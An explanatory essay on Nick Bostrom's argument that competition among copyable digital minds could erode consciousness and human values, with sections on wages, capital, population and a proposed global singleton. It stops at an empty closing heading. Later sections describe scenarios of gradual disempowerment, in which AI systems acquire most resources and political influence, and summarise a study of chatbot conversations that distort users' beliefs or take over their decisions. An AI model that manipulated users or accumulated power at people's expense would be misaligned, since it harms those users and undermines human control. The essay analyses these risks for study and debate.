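# Nick Bostrom on how competition could erode human values

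## How competition could eliminate what we value

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and directed it from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He argues that if future minds compete freely for resources, the types that spread may lack consciousness, pleasure, or any interest in doing things for their own sake. This could happen without a war or an accident. The economy could keep growing and technology could keep improving while everything that made them worth having disappeared.

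Bostrom set this out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which he had circulated in draft in May 2001. He later revised the online version. In chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he returned to the idea and combined it with an economic argument about digital workers and their wages. In both works he argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out this outcome, but he does not predict it.

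The argument relies on natural selection, which can also operate outside biology. According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), it requires only that some types reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that make the difference. Software meets both conditions if its owners make more copies of the programs that earn more money. A type's fitness, in this broad sense, is how well it spreads in a given environment, whether by having offspring, copying itself or winning resources.

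Bostrom often has in mind emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains (his 2004 paper calls them "uploads"). To make one, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices at high resolution, and use image-processing software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A sufficiently large computer would then run a model of the whole brain. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. The wider term "digital mind" covers both emulations and AI built in any other way. Bostrom sets the 2014 version in what he calls a multipolar outcome, a world after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) in which several powers compete and none is in control.

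### The Panglossian view

Many people assume that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or machines, will go on leading in desirable directions. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It is based on the past record. Life began with unconscious replicators and went on to produce minds, language and reason, and over the last few centuries people have become richer, longer-lived and better informed.

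One of his objections is that the record may be due to luck, and that we would have trouble noticing if it were. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any creature can wonder about its origins. Observers on the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken history of success, as would observers in a universe where life nearly always succeeds. Since both hypotheses predict the history we see, we can't use that history to tell which is true. This is an observation selection effect, because only the lucky planets have anyone on them to collect the evidence. Bostrom had already concluded in *Existential Risks* (2002) that past survival on such a lucky planet gives no reason to expect future success, though he warned that the theory of these effects was still unsettled.

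Bostrom later qualified this point himself. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked what our existence reveals about how easily intelligence evolves, and found that the answer depends on which of two principles one accepts. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of the people created, and know nothing else. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from whichever group exists, so heads and tails stay equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence favours the world with more people, so tails becomes a hundred times likelier than heads. The 99.9% argument works under the first assumption. Under the second, a universe where life succeeds on every planet gains a factor of a thousand over one where it succeeds on one planet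 in a thousand. Our existence is then strong evidence that we were not just lucky. Shulman and Bostrom do not settle the dispute, though they remark that some will object to drawing such large empirical conclusions from almost nothing.

Even under the Self-Sampling Assumption, there is some usable evidence. The filter guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom think this rules out some of the ways intelligence might have been a fluke. It can't rule out all of them, since the wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system and may have been very lucky to have one.

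Little of Bostrom's case depends on past progress having been lucky. His other objection is that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the trend could still stop or reverse. Consciousness and play spread among our ancestors because they aided survival and reproduction in certain kinds of bodies and surroundings. If the surroundings change enough, these traits may stop helping. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to the middle of chapter 11, attributes the same view of evolution to the 2014 book. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside both sudden extinction and any decline into simpler forms of life. In the two scenarios he describes, complexity and intelligence continue to rise.

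### Minds that outsource themselves

The scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with people who become emulations and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single faculties of a mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to modules from other minds. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which creates pressure to standardise. Emulations then begin to pay for work they used to do themselves. One gives up arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module whenever it has accounts to do. It hires a language module to phrase its thoughts, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life accordingly. Each purchase is sensible on its own. Emulations are free to keep their own faculties, but those that do produce less than their rivals and are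 displaced over time.

Whether this happens depends on what size of bundle is efficient. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only with a language module fitted to it, and both need an executive module fitted to them. The best package might then be about as large and as integrated as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible, and that standardisation might prove almost completely unworkable, but he sees no reason to count on it. Human minds may be a good design only for something made of neurons inside a skull. Once engineers can copy modules at will, run fast links between parts of different brains and build architectures that no biological tissue could support, the best design may be very different. As relevant background, Bostrom cites Ronald Coase's 1937 paper on the economics of the firm, which argues that companies do some work in-house because using a market has costs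 of its own. Similarly, whole minds would have an advantage only if the costs of trading between modules were high.

The structures that replace human-like minds could be smaller than a human mind (a single module), much larger (a vast colony of modules), or similar in size but built very differently. To judge whether they would matter morally, Bostrom looks at how we already treat things above and below the level of a person. We value corporations and states only for what they do for people, because we assume they have no experience beyond that of their members, and we dissolve them without regret when they stop being useful. Below the level of a person, nobody thinks it wrong to delete a piece of code, or to remove a faulty module from a patient's brain if the rest then works better. As for alien structures about as complex as a brain, he thinks most of us would care about them only if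 they could have conscious experience. A society could therefore contain structures far more intelligent than any human and still have nobody whose welfare counts.

On this view, replacing biological humans with machines is not a loss in itself, since it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The catastrophe is that these particular machines would leave no one to benefit from the wealth they produce, and wealth is good because it is good for someone. Bostrom's best-known description of such a world, from 2014, is "a Disneyland without children."

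The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is from "unlike a human mind" to "not conscious". He shows that a society without conscious beings is conceivable, which is all he says he needs, but he gives no argument that a colony of modules would feel nothing. He relies mainly on a comparison with corporations, which may not carry over. Employees communicate slowly, through speech and writing, whereas the modules in his story exchange signals at high bandwidth, which seems closer to how the parts of a single brain communicate.

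The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested a more specific reason for expecting unconscious minds. She thinks conscious processing is for tasks that take effort, and a superintelligence might find everything easy enough to do automatically. Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks she underrates competition, because a superintelligence competing with ten thousand others for the same ground will not find everything easy. Neither claims to know, but if he is right about competition and she is right about what consciousness is for, competition might help to preserve consciousness, the reverse of what Bostrom fears.

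### Drudgery, joy and whatever pays

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious. He observes that much of the meaning of human life comes from things people enjoy for their own sake: jokes, love, games, art, friendship, food, raising children, finding things out. Our ancestors' taste for these things was adaptive, but in a future economy the fittest type might have no such tastes and do repetitive work without pause, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing, if it is conscious and pursues worthwhile activities for their own sake. The workers in this scenario are conscious but not eudaemonic, and he regards their world as radically impoverished.

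The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that harsh competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, *necessarily* eliminates whatever is not maximally productive, including love and hobbies. Bostrom claims only that we have no grounds to be confident activities like ours will remain competitive.

A decade later, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom asked whether the emulated workers would be happy. He argued that we could infer little about an emulation's mood from its circumstances, because its owner could adjust that mood directly, by the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. He therefore rejected two ways of answering the question. One is to imagine working without end and never seeing one's family again, which suggests that emulations would be wretched.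 The other is to rely on surveys of living people, who mostly call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood brought the highest return, so the happiness of emulations would depend on which moods made them most productive.

Nobody knows which state of mind would make emulations most productive. If it is joyful eagerness in most jobs, Bostrom writes, the emulation economy "could be quite paradisiacal". Emulations need never be ill or injured. Virtual scenery would cost little, so they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, well fed and comfortably dressed. But the best workers might equally be sullen or anxious, focused on finishing the task without a mistake, while cheerful ones waste effort on flights of fancy that their employer does not want. He asks the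 reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, some 49 years away.

The history of human happiness offers weak support for the hopeful answer. People in most times and places seem to have been at least moderately happy, which suggests that moderate happiness was adaptive and might be again. Bostrom replies that it was adaptive for hunter-gatherers on the savannah. He also suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it signaled good health and good standing to the rest of the group, so that humans evolved to be happier than efficient work requires. That would weaken the hopeful case further, because an owner who can inspect a worker directly doesn't need the signal.

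In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, the economist Robin Hanson, who has studied the emulation economy in great detail, argued that emulations could be poor and still live in what we would regard as luxury, free of pain, hunger and cold. Another participant replied that this holds only as long as the luxury doesn't distract them, since emulations that care about their surroundings would lose out to those that don't. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract too much, but thought this quite compatible with luxury. Both accept Bostrom's framing, in which comfort survives if it is cheap and doesn't reduce output.

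Alternatively, the workers might feel neither pleasure nor pain. Humans inherited these feelings from other animals as a motivation system. A more advanced artificial agent might instead run on an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, with no counterpart to feeling good or bad.

### Could art and play survive as signals?

The peacock's tail may be the best evidence against the drudgery scenario. It is heavy and conspicuous, but it evolved because only a healthy bird can carry one, so peahens do well to prefer it. Biologists call such a display a costly signal, which is believable because it is hard to fake. Human dancing, poetry and expensive parties may advertise intelligence, resources or good allies in much the same way. People were already doing many such things in the Pleistocene, so these habits are not a by-product of modern affluence.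 If competition among our ancestors rewarded this apparent waste, competition among digital minds might do so too. It might even reward consciousness, if being conscious were a reliable sign of some other useful quality.

Bostrom thinks this possibility is hard to rule out, but he gives several reasons not to rely on it. Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, and a mind that reproduces by copying itself needs no mate. Display may also be an inefficient way to prove one's quality. A bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and certificates of ownership and largely ignores the applicant's watch. Digital minds might similarly hire auditors to inspect them directly and certify what they find. The certificate would still be hard to forge, which makes it credible, but an honest agent could get one with far fewer resources than a peacock puts into its tail. Finally, even if signalling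 lasts, the signals that survive might not be ones we value, since many costly signals have no value in themselves. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held potlatch ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth, and gang violence can also be a signal.

The point about mating is the easiest to answer. Schwitzgebel suggests in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that selection among superintelligences might favour great artistic taste or great benevolence. Bostrom's reply applies where Schwitzgebel attributes this to sexual selection. But Schwitzgebel also mentions selection between groups, which might favour loyalty and companionship, and groups of asexual copies can compete as well as any others. The reply about auditing seems stronger, though it assumes that an inspector could determine a mind's relevant qualities by examining its workings.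 For some qualities, such as how an agent will behave in an unforeseen situation, a long record of good conduct that required sacrifice might remain the better evidence.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

Eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted in two ways. They might gradually lose what they own until they die out, as usually happens when one species displaces another from its niche. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while other types multiply. If the two populations start out equal, and the eudaemonic one stays constant while the other doubles ten times, eudaemonic agents will make up only about 0.1% of the total.

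Bostrom doubts that such a small minority could keep its property for long. Even if it could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers, which he compares to a fire, would consume limited space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better purposes. Strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but most of the universe has no owner yet, and the more efficient colonisers would get there first.

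This is a judgement about missed opportunities, and a reader can accept the rest of the argument without sharing it. Somebody who cares mainly that good lives continue might be content with a small, secure and flourishing enclave. Bostrom compares the enclave with all the good lives that the remaining resources could have supported. He cares about the absolute quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents have, and their share matters only as a guide to it. He says that eudaemonic agents could be better off alongside non-eudaemonic ones, even with a smaller fraction of the world's resources, if the others enlarge the total enough, as property-owning robots with no feelings might.

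### When AI comes before emulation

Bostrom's 2004 story is mainly about emulations, and parts of it depend on them. The outsourcing scenario starts with a complete human mind that gives up its faculties one at a time. Asking whether owners would make their workers joyful or anxious assumes that the workers have something like human moods. Other parts apply to any software that can be copied. Such software can reproduce without mates, it can be inspected directly instead of having to display its qualities, and whichever type is most efficient steadily becomes more common.

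AI has arrived without emulation. The leading systems are neural networks that companies train on data, and none is a copy of a human brain. In 2014 Bostrom described this as the case in which the loss of consciousness is "most salient", because an AI's structure might be very different from that of a human mind. He thought that starting with emulations would give no lasting protection, since competition could still lead their owners to modify them until little of the human original was left, or to replace them with AI designed from scratch. But emulations would at least have started out conscious and with human tastes. Whether trained AI systems have any experience is an open question. If they have none, the uninhabited society could come about without anyone outsourcing a mind piece by piece. Such systems would only need to come to hold most of the world's resources, and the eudaemonic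 agents losing ground would be living human beings.

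## Wages, capital and population when minds can be copied

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* explains how most of the world's resources might pass to digital minds without theft or war. The underlying model, which Bostrom credits to Hanson, assumes that digital minds able to replace human workers are cheap, that they arrive fairly quickly, that governments regulate them lightly, and that property rights stay secure. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the start of the chapter, lists three results: wages fall to roughly the price of the machine substitute, capital earns all the income, and, if new minds draw on a common pool of resources when they are created, their numbers grow until resources run short.

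### Of horses and men

A machine complements labour when it makes workers more productive, and substitutes for labour when it does their job. Ploughs and carriages complemented horses by making their work more valuable, but tractors and cars later replaced them. Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, quotes Bostrom's figures for the United States, which had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of their unwanted horses to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food and glue.

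In a Hoover Institution discussion, the historian Matthew Lowenstein points out that railways and steamships took over long-distance haulage from horses, yet demand for horses rose at first because many more travellers needed carrying over short distances. An observer at the time could have wrongly concluded from decades of experience that machines were good for horses. Optimists about human workers usually argue in the same way, pointing out that machinery has raised wages for two centuries.

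The American horse population later recovered to just under 10 million, but only because people had become rich enough to keep horses for recreation. Similar demand might protect some human workers. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) expect machines to substitute for almost all human labour except where buyers want something made by a person.

### Where the income goes

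An employer will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If running the machine costs less than feeding and housing a human, wages drop below what a human needs to live. Bostrom estimates that capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, now receives about 30% of income, and he expects its share to approach 100%.

The comparison with horses fails here because horses owned nothing. If humans still own the machines, Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence*, their total income "would grow astronomically" even without wages. A tiny fraction of that income, shared through taxes or charity, could keep people with no savings in comfort. So a person's prospects depend on owning capital or being able to vote for its redistribution.

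Ownership is already far more unequal than income. The standard measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Poorer households that own anything mostly own a house, which is of little use in building robots or computers. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and kept saving, or to their heirs. Such a tax would be hard to collect, because owners can put a factory that needs no workers wherever taxes are lowest.

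### Could people keep earning a living?

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes at length, thinks smart machines will always be complements, though to different people. A doctor might become more like a therapist and motivational coach, and the very rich would employ personal servants at good wages. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

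Current evidence supports Cowen's view. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated that further automation would raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as labour's share of output fell. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that, by most estimates, firms cannot easily replace workers with capital. But all these figures come from economies in which machines still depend on human labour. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise while AI complements labour and fall if it becomes a perfect substitute, and income shifts towards capital in both cases.

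Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power, or compute, can do any job if there is enough of it. Suppose an hour of some kind of work takes either one person or α units of compute, and each unit of compute could produce output worth A elsewhere. A person who does the job frees compute worth α × A, so in the long run nobody will pay more than that for the work. If the job takes 1,000 units an hour and each is worth two cents, the wage can't exceed $20 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Output grows in step with compute, so labour's share of it goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and 10⁵⁴ for the capacity the economy might eventually reach. Even at 10¹⁸ operations per second each, ten billion brains would amount to one part in 10²⁶ of that capacity.

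Restrepo also answers the argument from comparative advantage. If people did one essential task and machines did the rest, the fixed supply of human work would limit growth, so it would be worth using compute for that task too. Only work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, might remain entirely human, and the same ceiling applies to its wages.

This leaves Cowen one serious argument. Restrepo assumes that a machine can make up for any missing "human touch" if it is good enough in other ways. If some buyers insist on a human however good the machine is, the ceiling on pay for that work disappears, and pay could rise with the buyers' wealth. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model with sufficiently advanced automation, then examines demand for human labour. Physical work might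 also delay this fall. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work is much harder to automate than thinking, and in its worked example labour keeps a substantial share of income for a long time but loses it by year 100.

Restrepo is more hopeful than Bostrom about pay, even without Cowen's route. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before the transition, while Bostrom thinks they could fall below subsistence. Both tie wages to the cost of a machine substitute, but Restrepo assumes that the supply of compute, including the energy to run it, can grow without limit, and in his model each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to output in the long run. If land or energy ran short while machine workers kept multiplying, each additional worker would add less to output, and human wages would fall too.

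### Why population would catch up

The economist Thomas Malthus, who died in 1834, argued that higher wages lead workers to raise more surviving children, who then compete for work and drive wages back down. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that something close to this condition held for most of history, and most people earned just enough to survive and bring up two children. The past two centuries seem to refute Malthus. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom put population growth at about 1% a year and economic growth at about 3%, which makes the average person steadily richer.

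He attributes this to two limits on reproduction that may not last. One is that our desires evolved before reliable contraception. People want sex, and often a few children to bring up, but few want as many descendants as possible. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology stood still, he expects selection would end it by favouring people who want children for their own sake or who instinctively dislike birth control. Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the research he cites. The other limit is that a couple can have only about one child a year, and each child takes some fifteen years to mature.

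An emulation is software, so it can copy itself almost instantly, and the copy is already an adult. If one emulation and all its copies each make one copy a day for 30 days, there will be 2³⁰ of them, or about 1.07 billion. Even if output doubled over the same month, which is roughly the pace Hanson foresees in *The Age of Em*, his book on the emulation economy, income per copy would fall by a factor of 2²⁹, or about 540 million.

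No real population would get that far, because every copy needs hardware to run on. Shulman and Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that hardware can multiply rapidly as long as what it produces pays for its manufacture. Under free competition, owners would keep adding copies until the last one barely covered its costs. Bostrom told Miles that subsistence for a digital mind would probably be cheaper than for a biological one, so wages could settle at a level that keeps copies running but is too low to keep humans from starving. Settling space would only postpone this. Even if colonists spread in all directions at the speed of light, the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time, which exponential population growth would eventually overtake.

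### Clans that save and clans that multiply

Some people can be well off even when the average person is poor. In chapter 11 Bostrom imagines a population divided into clans, each with its own policy on saving and on having children. The table shows wealth per head, as a multiple of its starting level, for two illustrative clans that start with equal numbers and equal capital. In both, capital grows by 5% a year after living expenses, but one clan's population grows by 2% a year and the other's by 8%.

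| | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing clan, keeping its own capital | 4.3 | 18 |
| Fast-growing clan, keeping its own capital | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Everyone, if the two clans share equally | 0.46 | 0.12 |

After 50 years, about 95% of all people belong to the fast-growing clan. The average person is poorer than at the start, while members of the other clan are four times richer. Equal sharing helps the fast-growing clan at any given date, but it does not stop the decline. After a century of sharing, everyone is poorer than the fast-growing clan was after 50 years without sharing.

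Redistribution without limits on births spreads poverty, because people outside a clan then pay for its new members. With digital minds this could happen in weeks. Bostrom argued in 2004 that a program guaranteeing a minimum income to freely copying emulations would quickly go bankrupt. One remedy is to require parents to endow their offspring from their own wealth. Participants in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion considered treating all copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income to share. Others asked what would happen to copies that had come to differ from the original and wanted to leave, and who would enforce the rule. The problem of enforcement leads Bostrom to global coordination.

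Trammell and Patel describe a similar pair of outcomes. If nobody redistributes wealth, patient savers eventually dominate, and if governments cap inequality, those with the most children may dominate instead. Neither policy favours the eudaemonic agents Bostrom wants to preserve, since a clan can save or multiply without enjoying anything.

### Voluntary slaves

Bostrom thinks legal freedom could do very little to protect digital workers, because an employer who can copy minds needs to find only one person who would freely agree to work all day for bare subsistence. Each copy of that person would also agree, and none would use their freedom to resign. Bostrom calls such workers voluntary slaves. The economist Bryan Caplan makes a related point in an Econlib review of Hanson's book, asking why most emulations wouldn't be copies of humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

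In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson objected to the comparison with slavery. He wrote that most people in history were poor and that a typical poor person did not live like a slave. Another comment dismissed the idea of selecting workers who would donate all their earnings to an employer as fanciful. Workers near subsistence have little to donate, so an employer need only find people willing to have copies made at that wage. Such people are probably much more common than people who would donate everything, which makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to reach.

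### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

Bostrom describes a possible future where most humans are "idle rentiers" living meagrely on savings or state subsidies, surrounded by medicine and technology they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely, arguing that humans with some investments would do well unless they lost their property or multiplied too fast.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that human owners of capital might lose their position even if nobody broke the law. Landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within two centuries they were minor players. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, often through firms in which landowners had no stake. Owners in an AI economy would also have to invest in things they did not understand, run by AI managers who knew far more.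 Even small losses would compound, so that if 1% of wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners have 37% left after 100 rounds, and if half passes each time, they have 0.1% after ten.

Millidge expects that humans would probably still live much better than they do now. His analogy between humans and the aristocracy displaced by industrialists is incomplete, because the industrialists were people with full property rights. Humanity as a whole loses its share only if AI systems can own capital, or control it in practice. Millidge advises preventing the emergence of AI populations that can trade and support themselves.

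Voting is the other protection, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is weaker than it looks. People influence markets and governments by buying and voting, but also because these systems can't run without them. Pay for human labour makes up about 60% of American GDP. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, rather than dependent on its citizens' work, would have little incentive to keep them represented. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Comments on *Superintelligence 17* add that if every digital mind has a vote, anyone who can pay for enough copies can decide an election.

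Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of labour's bargaining power. They argue that a group may have power because it can cause destruction, even if production no longer depends on it. They do not expect this to preserve democracy by default, and they acknowledge that the ability to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses, is one of the main worries about AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios such as this one for treating technology as the main driver of events. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse the decline, such as people coming to see AI as a threat and organising against it. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed. It does less to answer the point about incentives, because workers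 have little leverage in a strike if their employer no longer needs them.

Some data exist on how AI affects people's control over their own lives, though on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In separate data from users who had left feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them more favourably than average. The researchers do not know why cases increased,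 and the change may reflect who leaves feedback. They mostly measured the potential for harm within single conversations. These measurements have almost no bearing on who will own capital or control governments decades from now, because a user whose beliefs and decisions were entirely her own could still lose her wages, savings and political influence.

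## Why Bostrom proposes a single global decision-maker

If markets favour whichever minds compete best, anyone who wants conscious and playful minds to survive has to interfere with the competition. In 2004, Bostrom supposed that competition leads by default to one of his two bad scenarios, and asked what kind of interference could work. He reached his answer by ruling out the alternatives.

Bostrom rejects the argument that people should do nothing because fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. If a plague killed every mammal, he replies, the germ would have proved fitter than its victims, but its victory would not be a good thing. He also rejects despair over the idea that nobody can stop evolution. He thinks people could redirect it, but only together. If some of them live eudaemonic lives while others pursue fitness, the fitness-seekers will take over even from a small minority.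 That leaves two policies. A society could prevent non-eudaemonic types from arising, or it could arrange for eudaemonic types to do best.

### Why prevention fails

Copying errors would be easy to prevent. Software can check a copy against the original several times before anyone runs it, and engineers could encrypt the controls of self-replicating machines so that any random change would almost certainly break the machines. Biological parents could screen embryos for mutations.

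But agents also change by growing up, learning, meeting new ideas and gaining abilities, and minds that swap modules could combine them with unforeseen results. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban experiment, enhancement and reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if that helped them spread, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He supports prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

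### Changing what pays

Which types spread depends on laws and institutions as well as on nature. Together these make up the fitness function, and a government can change the part it controls. A ban on outsourcing would be a crude way to do this, since it would also prevent outsourcing where it works best. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own faculties.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a mind that outsources earns 120 a year and a whole mind earns 100, so that outsourcers gradually take over. The government then taxes each outsourcer 15 and shares the revenue among the whole minds. If the two groups are equal in number, whole minds end up with 115 and outsourcers with 105, so whole minds start to spread. As they do, each one's share of the revenue shrinks, because fewer outsourcers pay the tax and more whole minds divide it.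 The population settles when a quarter of the minds are outsourcers and every mind ends up with 105. Both types survive, but each mind has an eighth less than the 120 it would have earned if all of them had outsourced.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a similar tax for the present day, a surcharge on the tokens (small chunks of text) that AI models process for customers. Their aim, however, is to protect public revenue and living standards.

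### Why markets would not do it unaided

Bostrom doubts that it would be enough for people who value eudaemonic lives to pay for them out of their own pockets, without any subsidy, partly because their property may not be secure. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could rob the others through a coup, many small thefts, or unfair laws that they get governments to pass. Each side could rob the other, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance.

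Secure property also wouldn't settle who gets the unclaimed parts of the universe, a race that Hanson modelled in 1998. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi summarises the idea that settlers who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually lose out to those who don't. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that an early lead matters so much because nothing travels faster than light, so colonisation spreads as a wave, and whoever reaches a region first may hold it for good. Suppose one lineage saves some of what it finds for art and comfort and launches two ships from each stop, while another launches three. As long as there is room for all of them, the three-ship lineage has over 3,000 times as many ships after 20 stops.

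Values may also drift. Even if everyone starts out eudaemonic, some will change over time or have offspring who differ from them, and the eudaemonic population will shrink unless equally many change back. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an agent about to alter its own mind would first authorise a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, to undo any change the original would not have approved.

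His remaining reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $1,000 to ensure that eudaemonic agents exist in the distant future, and that $100 from each would be enough. Everyone would gain if all of them contributed. But if one person's $100 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that person gets a tenth of a cent's worth of benefit from it, so nobody contributes and the eudaemonic type disappears. A government can solve this within its own borders by taxing everybody, but it can't tax other countries, which are also tempted to let someone else pay.

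### Why one country can't do it alone

A state that subsidises eudaemonic lives gives up some output, and so can invest less than a rival that pursues only growth. Selection then returns, now among states. If two states start with equal wealth and one grows at 5% a year and the other at 4%, the slower one will have 28% of their combined wealth after a century and 0.8% after five centuries. In an economy of digital minds the decline could be far quicker. If one state's wealth doubled every 30 days and the other's every 37.5 days, the slower one's share would fall below 1% in less than three years.

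Bostrom adds that the damage could start before any decline, because a state may drop its policy if it expects to lose by keeping it.

This argument has a gap. After 500 years of 4% growth, the slower power is about 330 million times richer than when it began, so slower growth alone does not force it to abandon its way of life. It has to do so only if its rival can conquer it, or outbid it for land, energy or other things that both need. Bostrom's assumptions about property and the race for space give him reason to expect this, but a local policy then fails more because of those assumptions than because of the difference in growth rates.

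### What counts as a singleton

If selection reappears wherever there are rivals, Bostrom's solution is a level of organisation with no rivals above or beside it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

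All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but they could take many forms. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost undetectable. It could even be a moral code requiring its followers to favour one another in all their dealings. Once enough people followed the code and could spot those who didn't, joining would be in everybody's interest, and the code might spread worldwide and enforce itself without any central office. People inside a singleton could pursue quite different goals, as they do in a liberal state, and non-eudaemonic agents could live there too.

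Distance would make this harder, since a command might take thousands of years to reach a remote colony. Bostrom suggests sending out only colonisers with a built-in desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their offspring. The singleton could delay wide settlement until it knew how to build such colonisers. This relies on the kind of control over future minds that Bostrom thought unachievable when he rejected prevention. However, the singleton would need to fix only one trait.

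In his 2005 paper, Bostrom calls it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and better surveillance and lie detection could take the trend further. A catastrophe might speed it up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He concedes that cryptography might work against the more centralised kinds of singleton. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. *Superintelligence 17* names Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that several competing powers are more likely.

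### From many powers to one

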